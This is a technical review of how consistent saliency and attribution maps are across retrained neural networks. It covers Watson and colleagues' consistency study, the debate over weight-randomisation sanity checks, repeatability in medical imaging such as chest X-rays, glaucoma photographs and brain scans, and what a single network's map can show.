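Two equally accurate networks may have different maps because they rely on different parts of the image. On this view, the maps are faithful, and retraining changes what a network learns. The opposing view is that the networks rely on mostly the same evidence, and the maps differ because the explanation method adds noise or misses this shared evidence.

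Plain saliency and occlusion maps are deterministic, so they can differ between training runs only if the trained networks compute different functions. But the functions may differ only trivially. Researchers still dispute whether large differences between maps reflect large differences in the evidence the networks use.

### The case against the networks

Watson and colleagues attributed the variation to the networks. They trained models on MNIST and on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays. They used only the 77,483 X-rays labeled for the presence or absence of edema, a build-up of fluid, and 47.2% of these showed it. Between runs they changed the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. Changing the dropout rate strictly changes the training set-up, but it affected the results about as much as the other two changes.

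They made maps with SHAP and Integrated Gradients and computed their consistency score, which is 1 if a linear classifier cannot tell two networks' maps apart and 0 if it always can. Besides ordinary networks, they tested GaborNet, whose first layer can learn only striped patterns modelled on biological vision. They also tested a support vector machine, a classifier that is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between classes.

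| Model | Maps | Consistency, overall | Data order | Seed | Dropout rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MNIST* | | | | | | |
| Fully connected network | SHAP | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 98.1% |
| One convolutional layer | SHAP | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 98.3% |
| Two convolutional layers | SHAP | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 99.0% |
| GaborNet | SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| ResNet18 | SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 99.4% |
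| Ensemble of ten ResNets | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.23 | – | 99.1% |
| Support vector machine | SHAP | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – | 94.1% |
| Two convolutional layers | Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Ensemble of three networks | Integrated Gradients | 0 | – | 0 | – | 99.3% |
| *Chest X-rays* | | | | | | |
| DenseNet-121 | SHAP | 0.33 | – | 0.33 | – | 75.7% |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | SHAP | 0.34 | – | 0.37 | – | 80.8% |
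| DenseNet-121 | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.20 | – | 75.7% |

The average consistency of about 33% given in the abstract is the SHAP figure for single DenseNets on X-rays, not an average over all the networks. It means that the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time. Most of the MNIST networks scored close to 0. The samples are small, with a count of between 2 and 12 beside each overall score. The paper describes these counts as comparisons in one place and as models in another.

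Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, helped in only one case. Ten ResNets trained to make varied predictions scored 0.22, compared with 0 for a single ResNet18. Combining three DenseNets raised accuracy on X-rays by five points but left consistency almost unchanged. Each DenseNet learned from a subset of the training images, which may have added variation.

Watson and colleagues also checked whether the explanations were causing the inconsistency. They measured infidelity, the error in using a map to predict how a change to the image will affect the network's output, and sensitivity, how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Consistency had a correlation of only 0.4 with infidelity and −0.3 with sensitivity. They reasoned that if the maps are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the trained networks.

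A comparison of hidden layers seemed to support the view that the variation comes from the networks. In MNIST networks with different seeds, the final layers were very similar, which would explain the equal accuracy, but the convolutional layers were not, which would explain the different maps. The final evidence was that SHAP gave consistent maps for the support vector machine, which was itself stable.

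### How well the argument holds up

The two correlations are weak evidence. Nine of the models have SHAP scores, and if each contributed one point, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.84, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. The signs also don't support a simple conclusion. Infidelity is an error, so the positive correlation means that less faithful maps tended to be more consistent. The negative correlation with sensitivity is what one would expect if unstable explanations contributed to the variation.

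The layer comparison doesn't establish much either. SHAP and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so different middle layers matter only if they change the output for some image. Comparing the networks' outputs on the altered images that the two methods use would test whether this happens, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The consistency score cannot fall any further once the classifier is right every time, so ResNet18 and GaborNet both score 0 even if the maps of one vary far more than those of the other. A low score may also mean only that the classifier recognises each network by its confidence. The SHAP scores of an image add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output, and a linear classifier can compute that sum.

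For three randomly chosen X-rays, the SHAP maps of two DenseNets differed visibly, partly in the background and partly over the lungs and heart.

SHAP's random sampling probably does not explain the low scores by itself. If the noise is fresh for every image, it has the same distribution in both networks' maps, so the classifier cannot use it to tell them apart. A random choice that stays fixed for all of one network's maps, such as the set of background images that fill in for missing pixels, could help the classifier identify the network. Watson and colleagues did compare networks with themselves, but the distances were exactly 0. Either they compared the same maps twice, or SHAP involved no fresh randomness in that trial.

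Hwang and colleagues compared the variation in explanations caused by SHAP's own randomness with that caused by randomness in training, and found that the larger source depended on the data. On two small tables, with 392 and 988 rows, explanations generally varied more with the training seed. On two tables of about 45,000 rows, they varied more with SHAP's seed. The tables held financial, census and medical records, so the relative sizes of the two sources may not carry over to images.

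The support vector machine is a limited control. Its training problem has a single best solution, so runs on the same data should produce practically the same function, whatever the seed or data order. Its high score shows that SHAP gives similar maps for nearly identical functions, but not whether SHAP exaggerates the differences between functions that are slightly less alike.

A consistency of 0.94 means that the classifier was right about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The shortfall from 1 may come from randomness in the explainer or from slight overfitting, since the paper describes the score as a training accuracy. But the support vector machines may also have differed from one another. With only the data order changed, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.77 points, compared with 0.025 for the network with one convolutional layer. The paper doesn't explain why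 support vector machines, which have a single optimum, varied so much.

The comparison between MNIST and X-rays is also confounded. The DenseNets started from pretrained weights, so different runs probably shared most of their starting weights. This may explain why the DenseNets scored higher than the MNIST networks, although the images and task difficulty also differed.

### Stable maps that ignore the network

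Consistency between runs is only useful if the map depends on the network. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no trained weights. Its map of a photograph would be the same for every run, so it would score a perfect 1 for consistency while containing no information about any of the networks.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular methods come close to this. They used two tests:

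- **Weight randomisation.** Replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compare the maps with the original.
- **Label randomisation.** Shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

If a map stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, it cannot depend on what the network learned. In the main test of this, on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. In another test, which trained a network on random labels, Guided Backpropagation maps still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

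For Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even if the gradient is random. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also attributed the similarity to this multiplication, and found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

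Convolution can produce edges in a saliency map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby positions are active. In an evenly coloured area, they are all active or all inactive, so the derivative is the same throughout. Where the brightness changes, the pattern of active positions changes too, and the map shows an edge even with a random filter.

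Guided backpropagation may have been so consistent between runs in Eitel and Ritter's Alzheimer's study because its maps hardly depend on the weights. Such maps would agree between runs whatever each network had learned.

Smoothing can have a similar effect. Ye and Farnia proved an upper limit on how much a SmoothGrad map changes when one training image is replaced. This limit falls towards zero as more noise is added, but their limit on the map's distance from the network's gradient grows in proportion to the noise. Choosing the noise level for stability alone would therefore favour so much smoothing that the map had little connection with the gradient.

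### Objections to the randomisation tests

One reply was that methods fail sanity checks because of the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and similar maps would be correct for both. To avoid this, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used images in which a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing was added to each digit. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the addition, and both were 99% accurate. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and the maps from both methods differed from those for a random network.

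They repeated this with pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one picture determined the label. The network was about 77% accurate, and both methods again highlighted the relevant picture. They presented only example maps, without similarity scores, but these show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld still held that an explanation must depend on the model, but they concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods that pass it.

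Binder and colleagues argued that randomising the top layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it can't affect the randomised layers above them. In a ResNet, the shortcuts carry values past the randomised layer, and in one experiment the logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, and a noisy map will do better on the test because it changes more.

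Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation outperformed plain gradients on a different measure, in which they replaced the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. But blurring the edges of an object would probably harm most classifiers, so a good result doesn't prove that the map reflects one particular network. They recommended randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, not as a way to rank methods.

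*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed that a small change let the gradient-times-input method pass checks it had failed. The change was to compare each pixel's scores across all classes instead of using one class alone. The paper called for less disruptive tests, because randomizing the weights or labels changes a network drastically. Retraining with a new seed is a much milder change, but nobody knows in advance how much the maps should differ.

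Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing networks, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It computes the entropy of each map's values, a measure of how spread out they are, and reports

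(entropy after randomisation − entropy before) / entropy before

A larger rise counts as better. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 result. Every method's maps changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, so every method passed the yes-or-no test, but none produced maps with entropy close to that of random maps. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests on a scale up to 1. The original and both new versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, so the rankings from the new versions are uncertain too.

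### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use weight randomisation tests, but usually with more caution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a particular task. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and compares maps by rank correlation and edge patterns.

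The conclusion can still depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps built into one image classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to those produced after its weights were fully randomised, which suggests that the weights hardly matter. But the overlap between the top 10% of image patches in the two sets of maps was only 0.109, about what chance would give.

*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a crop disease classifier, using 40 images. When only the final classifier was randomised, Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals, and SmoothGrad maps had one of 0.75. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, but SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.26 once the whole network was random. Binder and colleagues' objection also applies to the 0.75 figure, because the lower layers were still intact.

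*CASE* (2025) found that most methods' maps did not differ significantly between class labels, except on DenseNets. The methods' ranking on this test stayed the same across five DenseNets with different seeds, so a method can have a repeatable weakness even when individual maps vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It argues that researchers should test explanations against explicit alternatives, because many methods produce plausible results for random networks.

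New evidence also suggests that switching methods doesn't remove the variation between runs. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared four runs of networks that plan delivery routes. Two runs agreed on the most important stop only about half the time, whether the scores came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. This suggests that the variation comes from the networks, but the three methods are related and may share a weakness. Many stops also had nearly equal scores, so a small change could alter which came first. Agreement about the most important family of features was higher, at 0.63 to 0.99.

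### When should two maps agree?

An explanation method should give the same map for networks that compute the same function, and different maps for networks that rely on different evidence. Guided Backpropagation can fail both requirements, as an invented example with a single pixel shows. Let x be the pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1. One network outputs ReLU(x) − 0.5, and another outputs ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x). Both equal x − 0.5 at every brightness.

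At x = 0.2, the ordinary derivative is 1 in both networks. Guided Backpropagation gives 1 for the first network but 0 for the second, because the second network's only active ReLU receives a negative gradient, which the method discards. The method can therefore give different results for two networks that compute the same function, even though its results barely change when weights are randomized.

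Plain gradients pass this test, and they also distinguished Yona and Greenfeld's digit network from their shape network. However, a negligible difference between the functions two networks compute can produce a large difference between their gradient maps. Occlusion maps of probabilities can instead hide a real difference when the probabilities saturate.

Researchers could find out which has happened by exchanging the maps of two equally accurate networks. They would cover the regions that rank highest in the first network's map and measure the effect on the second network, then repeat this with the regions that rank highest in the second network's own map. If the effects are similar, the maps have exaggerated the difference between the networks. If covering the first network's regions affects the second network much less than covering its own, the two probably rely on different evidence.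 Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues ran a similar test by exchanging masks between networks trained to detect Alzheimer's disease, but they did not use plain saliency or occlusion maps.

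## How large is the variation in medical imaging?

Medical researchers often use attribution maps to argue that a network recognises a disease by its visible signs rather than by something incidental in the image. For example, in *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays* (2026), occlusion maps and two kinds of Grad-CAM map highlighted the same plausible areas of the body. The paper presents this as confirmation that its architecture learned to recognise fractures rather than shortcuts in the dataset. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), found heat maps or similar explanations in 37 studies, almost three-quarters of those it covered.

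Other researchers hope that maps will reveal new biomarkers, meaning signs of disease that doctors do not yet look for. Variation between runs threatens both uses. As Arun and colleagues pointed out, if a study relies on one network's map, a second network that performs similarly but produces a completely different map could undermine it.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images, some of which show a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The other has 14,863 images of either pneumonia or healthy lungs. For each collection, they trained two InceptionV3 networks to test whether the maps are repeatable within one architecture, and a DenseNet-121 to test whether they are reproducible in another.

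The two InceptionV3 networks performed similarly. Their AUCs were 0.889 and 0.907 for pneumothorax, and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia. AUC is the probability that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one.

Two of the eight methods have not yet appeared in this report. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, and XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients scores. Smoothed Integrated Gradients is the SmoothGrad variant that Woerl and colleagues used.

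Arun and colleagues compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM) and counted an average above 0.5 as a pass. They reported averages for only the most and least repeatable methods. For each of the others, the table gives a range inferred from those two averages and from whether the method passed. It also includes, for comparison, the average SSIM of random pairs of maps from a single network.

| Method | Pneumothorax: same X-ray, two networks | Pneumothorax: random pairs, one network | Pneumonia: same X-ray, two networks | Pneumonia: random pairs, one network |
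|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18–0.50 | 0.239 | 0.27–0.50 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.176 | 0.314 | 0.270 | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18–0.50 | 0.239 | 0.27–0.50 | 0.212 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.18–0.50 | 0.501 | 0.27–0.50 | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18–0.50 | 0.435 | 0.50–0.84 (pass) | 0.542 |
| XRAI | 0.643 (pass) | 0.631 | 0.836 (pass) | 0.646 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.18–0.50 | 0.359 | 0.50–0.84 (pass) | 0.299 |
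| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.50–0.64 (pass) | 0.627 | 0.50–0.84 (pass) | 0.564 |

Some of the passes are less impressive when compared with the random pairs. On pneumothorax, two networks' XRAI maps of the same X-ray were hardly more alike than one network's maps of different X-rays. On both collections, retraining the network changed the maps from SmoothGrad and its Integrated Gradients version more than changing the patient did. Martins found the same pattern in saliency maps of cartoon faces, which are aligned much like chest X-rays.

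Failing to reach 0.5 can also be misleading. Random pairs of plain gradient maps score only 0.20 to 0.24, so two networks' maps could be clearly more alike than random pairs and still score below 0.5.

XRAI's pneumonia maps are the clearest evidence of agreement, at 0.836 compared with 0.646. But XRAI divides the X-ray into regions before scoring them, so some of the similarity may come from the image itself. When Arun and colleagues replaced all the weights of a pneumothorax network with random ones, its XRAI maps still had an SSIM of 0.814 with the originals. The original maps were more similar to these than to maps from a second trained network.

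Between architectures, no method passed on pneumothorax. XRAI scored highest, at 0.487, and the plain gradient scored lowest, at 0.169. On pneumonia, XRAI (0.754), Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM passed, and SmoothGrad scored lowest, at 0.184. The ranking of methods depends on the measure. The group's earlier short paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, used rank correlation on the pneumonia images and found that Grad-CAM maps were the most alike across architectures.

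The study's main weakness is that it compares only one pair of InceptionV3 networks per collection, so it cannot show how much the similarity varies between pairs. Both networks in each pair started from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet, except in the final layer. Networks trained from scratch might differ more.

### Networks trained to mark the disease

Arun and colleagues also trained networks to locate the disease directly. For pneumothorax they used a U-Net, which labels every pixel as diseased or not, and for pneumonia a RetinaNet, which draws boxes. The outputs of two separately trained U-Nets had an SSIM of 0.976, and those of two RetinaNets had an SSIM of 0.802. Of the saliency maps, only XRAI's for pneumonia were more repeatable than the outputs of the network trained to locate the same disease.

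The U-Net's output is blank over most of the image, which raises SSIM and so favours the U-Net in this comparison. Even so, the U-Nets produced similar outputs without sharing any pretrained weights. This is probably because experts' outlines determine where a U-Net's output should be high, whereas a diagnosis label does not determine which pixels a classifier relies on.

Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, applied the same tests to 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands. Grad-CAM, XRAI, Integrated Gradients and its smoothed version passed the repeatability test, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad failed. Both versions of Integrated Gradients had failed on both chest collections, so a method that passes in one set-up may fail in another.

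Venkatesh and colleagues concluded that none of the six methods met all four of their criteria: repeatability, reproducibility, sensitivity to the weights and ability to locate abnormalities. However, they listed Integrated Gradients as passing the first three and described its localisation as reasonable. They did not state what localisation score a method needed to pass.

### Eye photographs and brain scans

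Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, studied glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. They had 739 photographs of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and set aside 148 for testing. They trained five networks for each of four architectures, again starting from ImageNet weights. Each network was trained on a different four-fifths of the training images, so any two of the five shared three-quarters of their images. The differences between their maps therefore reflect changes in the data as well as the random choices of training.

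Sigut and colleagues compared the maps by area rather than by individual pixel. For each map, they kept the pixels with values above 75% of the maximum and calculated what share of them lay in each of seven areas: six sectors of the optic disc and the background. They then computed the rank correlation between two networks' shares over all the test images.

The median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3. They were higher for ResNet50 and Xception, with some above 0.5. Maps from a trained network and a randomised copy also reached correlations of about 0.25, so maps from two trained VGG19 networks were often no more similar than these. The average correlation between maps from different architectures was about 0.125.

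Several features of the design may have lowered these figures. The training set was small, and a few extreme pixels can determine which areas count as important. Each map also explained the class its network predicted, even when the networks predicted different diagnoses. The medians pool seven methods, including occlusion, so they don't show which method was most consistent.

Sigut and colleagues thought that equally good networks could rely on different parts of the photographs because the photographs contain redundant information, so the disagreement was not necessarily a flaw in the maps.

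The results also show why a single network is unreliable for finding new biomarkers. In early glaucoma, the rim of the optic disc usually thins first in the temporal inferior and temporal superior sectors, but the maps most often peaked in the background, nasal and temporal areas. A researcher with one network might take this for a discovery, but another network of the same architecture could rank the areas quite differently.

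Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained ten networks with different seeds to distinguish 3D brain scans of 166 people with Alzheimer's disease from those of 512 healthy people. Their conference abstract, *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, includes an example in which the same area had positive scores in one network's map and negative scores in another's.

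One study measured agreement between networks by ranking the scores in each map and calculating an intraclass correlation with the networks as raters. This correlation is 1 if all raters give the same scores. None of the six methods, which included Grad-CAM and the gradient multiplied by the input, scored above 0.5.

The networks were 75% accurate, and labelling everyone in the dataset healthy would be 75.5% accurate. Much of the variation may therefore come from the networks being poorly trained. It's also unclear whether the ranking kept each score tied to its place in the brain. If it didn't, the figure measures how similarly the scores were distributed, but not whether the maps highlighted the same areas.

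Better networks also produced inconsistent maps in Eitel and Ritter's ten runs on brain scans and in Watson and colleagues' experiments with chest X-rays.

### How well maps match experts' marks

Two recent studies compared each run's maps with areas marked by experts rather than with maps from other runs. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, Du, Jena and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to sort chest X-rays into five diseases and a healthy class. They ran each of three training methods five times, changing only the random starting weights between runs. They made a mask from the strongest part of each saliency map, then divided the mask's overlap with the expert-marked area by the total area the two covered.

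This overlap varied substantially between runs, though Du and colleagues reported the values only in a plot, without exact numbers. Accuracy also varied, by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points around averages of 57% to 60%, so some of the variation in overlap may come from less accurate runs. The test set had only 91 images, so a single image changes the accuracy by 1.1 points.

Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, looked for image defects rather than disease. One task was to detect foreign objects, such as buttons, in chest X-rays. The other was to detect heart scans that wrongly showed the left ventricular outflow tract, a passage out of the heart. They trained three networks with different seeds for each task and architecture. A map counted as a hit if its highest point was within 15 pixels of the expert's box.

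The table gives the ResNets' average hit rate and its standard deviation over the three seeds. NormGrad, the method the paper recommends, multiplies the strength of a layer's activations by the strength of their gradients. Its multi-layer version combines maps from four layers.

| Method | Foreign objects | Heart scans |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.663 ± 0.013 | 0.106 ± 0.058 |
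| Guided Backpropagation | 0.640 ± 0.053 | 0.152 ± 0.075 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.545 ± 0.018 | 0.547 ± 0.020 |
| NormGrad, one layer (3 by 3 version) | 0.853 ± 0.003 | 0.430 ± 0.185 |
| NormGrad, several layers (3 by 3 version) | 0.845 ± 0.005 | 0.602 ± 0.061 |

The accuracy of the single-layer NormGrad maps was almost the same in every run on foreign objects but varied greatly on heart scans, so a method's stability depends on the task.

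The hit rate can be stable even when the maps disagree. If two networks' Grad-CAM maps each hit the target in 54.5% of the images, both might hit it in as few as 9% of them. If each hits in 85.3%, both must hit in at least 71%, but they could still point to different foreign objects in X-rays that contain several.

### The designs side by side

| Study | What changed between networks | Networks | Measure | Result |
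|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun and colleagues | Random choices, with shared pretrained weights | 2 per collection, plus 1 of another architecture | SSIM | 0.18–0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.27–0.84 for pneumonia within one architecture |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Separate training; architecture | Not stated | Pass or fail | 4 of 6 methods repeatable |
| Sigut and colleagues | Training images and random choices | 5 for each of 4 architectures | Rank correlation over seven areas | Medians of 0–0.25 for two architectures, higher for the other two |
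| Shi and colleagues | Seed | 10 | Intraclass correlation | No method above 0.5 |
| Du and colleagues | Starting weights | 5 for each of 3 training methods | Overlap with experts' marks | Varied substantially |
| Ozer and colleagues | Seed | 3 per task and architecture | Share of maps that peak at the marked area | Standard deviation from 0.000 to 0.185 |

The results can't be combined into a single figure for medical imaging, because the measures use different scales and some of the networks were weak. Only three studies (Shi et al., Du et al. and Ozer et al.) repeated training more than twice on the same data, and two of them measured agreement with experts instead of agreement between maps.

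### What one map can tell a clinician

A clinician who sees one network's map cannot tell which of its details would reappear after retraining, so it is safer to treat a highlighted area as a suggestion about where to look than as the reason for the diagnosis. A dark area of the map is not evidence of healthy tissue. Ozer and colleagues and the review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) both recommend that radiologists use maps to support their own judgment.

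Maps may also add little beyond the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a network's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% were changed for the worse or otherwise incorrectly.

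Variation in a map's details may matter little if the highlighted area still covers the finding. If a map highlights the area around a fracture, the clinician can check the image for a break. NormGrad's results on foreign objects support this view, as do those of Venkatesh and colleagues, in which six methods separated marked from unmarked pixels with AUCs of 0.755 to 0.863.

Such scores can be easy to reach, however. Arun and colleagues averaged all the experts' pneumonia boxes from the training and validation images into one map and used it for every patient. Its AUC was 0.886, almost the same as XRAI's 0.890. On a stricter measure that gives no credit for the many healthy pixels, XRAI was the only map method significantly better than the average map, with 0.519 against 0.465 for pneumonia and 0.224 against 0.142 for pneumothorax. Two networks trained to locate disease scored higher, RetinaNet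 with 0.596 for pneumonia and the U-Net with 0.404 for pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend such networks when the user needs the location. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that seven map methods were compared with radiologists on ten chest conditions, and all seven located the findings less well than the radiologists did.

A map can also explain a diagnosis without locating the disease well. A network might recognise a pneumothorax by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, and much of the tube can lie outside the area experts marked as diseased. A map that highlights the tube would correctly show that the network may miss untreated patients. If the network from another run relied on the edge of the lung, its map would look different but could be just as faithful to how that network works. Proposed biomarkers have no expert markings to check a map against,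 so a highlight that appears in only one run is weak evidence of a new sign of disease.

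## What can one network's map show about what was learned?

In an invented example, researchers train a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, half from North hospital and half from South. Pneumonia appears in 80% of North's X-rays and 20% of South's. North's technicians place a metal letter N in the corner of every X-ray, and North's scanner leaves a thin bright border along the bottom edge. South's X-rays have neither. One training run produces a network whose occlusion map highlights the letter, because covering it lowers the network's predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.90 to 0.40.

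People could use this map to support any of three claims:

- This network responds to the letter.
- Networks of this set-up tend to respond to the letter.
- The letter, more than other parts of the image, is related to pneumonia in the data.

Variation between runs leaves the claim about this network standing but undermines the other two.

### Auditing one network

If the hospitals deploy this network, its predictions will depend on the letter even if 99 other networks would have ignored it. An audit should find such quirks.

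The auditors still have to check whether the map is right. They could erase the letter from North's X-rays, add it to South's, and record how the predictions change. These edits keep the images realistic, unlike covering the letter with a grey square.

It is harder to show that a network does not rely on the letter. Suppose another network gives a probability of 0.90 if it detects either the letter or the border, and 0.40 if it detects neither. In an image with both, covering only one leaves the probability at 0.90, so the occlusion map is blank in both places even though the network depends on them. An audit also no longer applies once the hospitals retrain the network, since the new one may rely on something else.

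Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made a similar distinction between explaining a model and explaining the data. They compared two versions of SHAP that fill in missing features differently. The interventional version ignores any correlation with the known features, while the observational version uses values that usually occur with them.

In one test, a linear model predicted deaths within five years from the health records of 25,535 people, without using their body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no importance, while the observational version gave it some because it correlates with features that the model did use. In another test, on loan applications, Chen and colleagues replaced each applicant's most important features with average values. This lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the interventional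 version had chosen the features.

Occlusion resembles the interventional version because it covers the letter and leaves the border in place. It is therefore more useful for auditing a network than for studying the data.

### From one network to the set-up

If one network relies on the letter, the set-up can produce networks that do so. This may be reason enough to crop the letters out of the training images, but one network is weak evidence of how common such networks are.

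If a share p of all runs rely on the letter, the chance that n independent runs all do so is pⁿ. This chance is below 5% when p is less than 0.05^(1/n), so finding that all n runs rely on the letter rules out any p below that value with 95% confidence. The last column of the table shows how easily someone who checks only a few runs can miss a problem.

| Number of runs | Lowest plausible share if all of them rely on the letter | Chance that none does if the true share is 20% |
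|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | 37% | 51% |
| 5 | 55% | 33% |
| 10 | 74% | 11% |
| 100 | 97% | Almost 0 |

A thousand maps from one network still count as one run. If all the runs start from the same pretrained weights, the result applies only to networks that start from those weights.

### From the network to the data

A network that relies on the letter probably learned to do so because the letter accompanied pneumonia in the training images. Researchers can confirm that the two appeared together by counting the X-rays, without using a map.

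The map is more misleading about what it leaves out. The border is related to pneumonia in exactly the same way as the letter, but this network's map doesn't show it. Another run's map might highlight only the border. High accuracy doesn't solve the problem. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even a network with 100% accuracy on a dataset may have ignored features that help determine the labels.

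Re Depaolini and Hasson found that their VGG networks predicted authenticity ratings mainly by tracking image quality, which is correlated with authenticity. These networks' maps are therefore poor evidence of what makes an image look authentic to people. Where the ten runs of another architecture agreed, the pattern is probably typical of that set-up, but training with more seeds can't show that it reflects human judgment.

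Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to test how well explanations identify the features that matter in data. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use a few features from each correlated group and leave out the rest. The observational version of SHAP found more of the 40 genes than the interventional version, because it shared credit among correlated genes.

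In the X-ray example, an observational method would assign importance to both the letter and the border, even for a network that uses only the letter. That would help someone looking for patterns in the data but mislead someone auditing the network.

### Equally good networks in five datasets

Researchers call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event (*The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning*, 2025).

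In September 2026, Apicella and colleagues published a large study of this effect. They varied only the starting weights, only the data order, only the dropout pattern, or all three together. They trained 100 networks for each combination of these four conditions, five datasets and four batch sizes, for a total of 8,000.

Three of the datasets are tabular: ISOLET (recordings of spoken letters), Optical Digits (handwritten digits reduced to 64 values) and Waveform (measurements of waves). The networks trained on these were fully connected, with two hidden layers. The networks trained on the two image datasets, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, were ResNet-20s. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and its standard deviation for batches of 32.

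| Dataset | Everything varied | Starting weights varied | Data order varied | Dropout varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 86.3 ± 0.9 |
| Optical Digits | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 95.8 ± 0.3 |
| Waveform | 84.3 ± 1.2 | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 83.2 ± 1.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 93.1 ± 0.2 | 93.0 ± 0.2 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7 ± 0.4 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 86.8 ± 0.3 |

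Apicella and colleagues then measured the top-k overlap between maps from networks that predicted the same class. They made the maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. They plotted the overlaps but did not report the values, so only the comparisons between conditions are clear.

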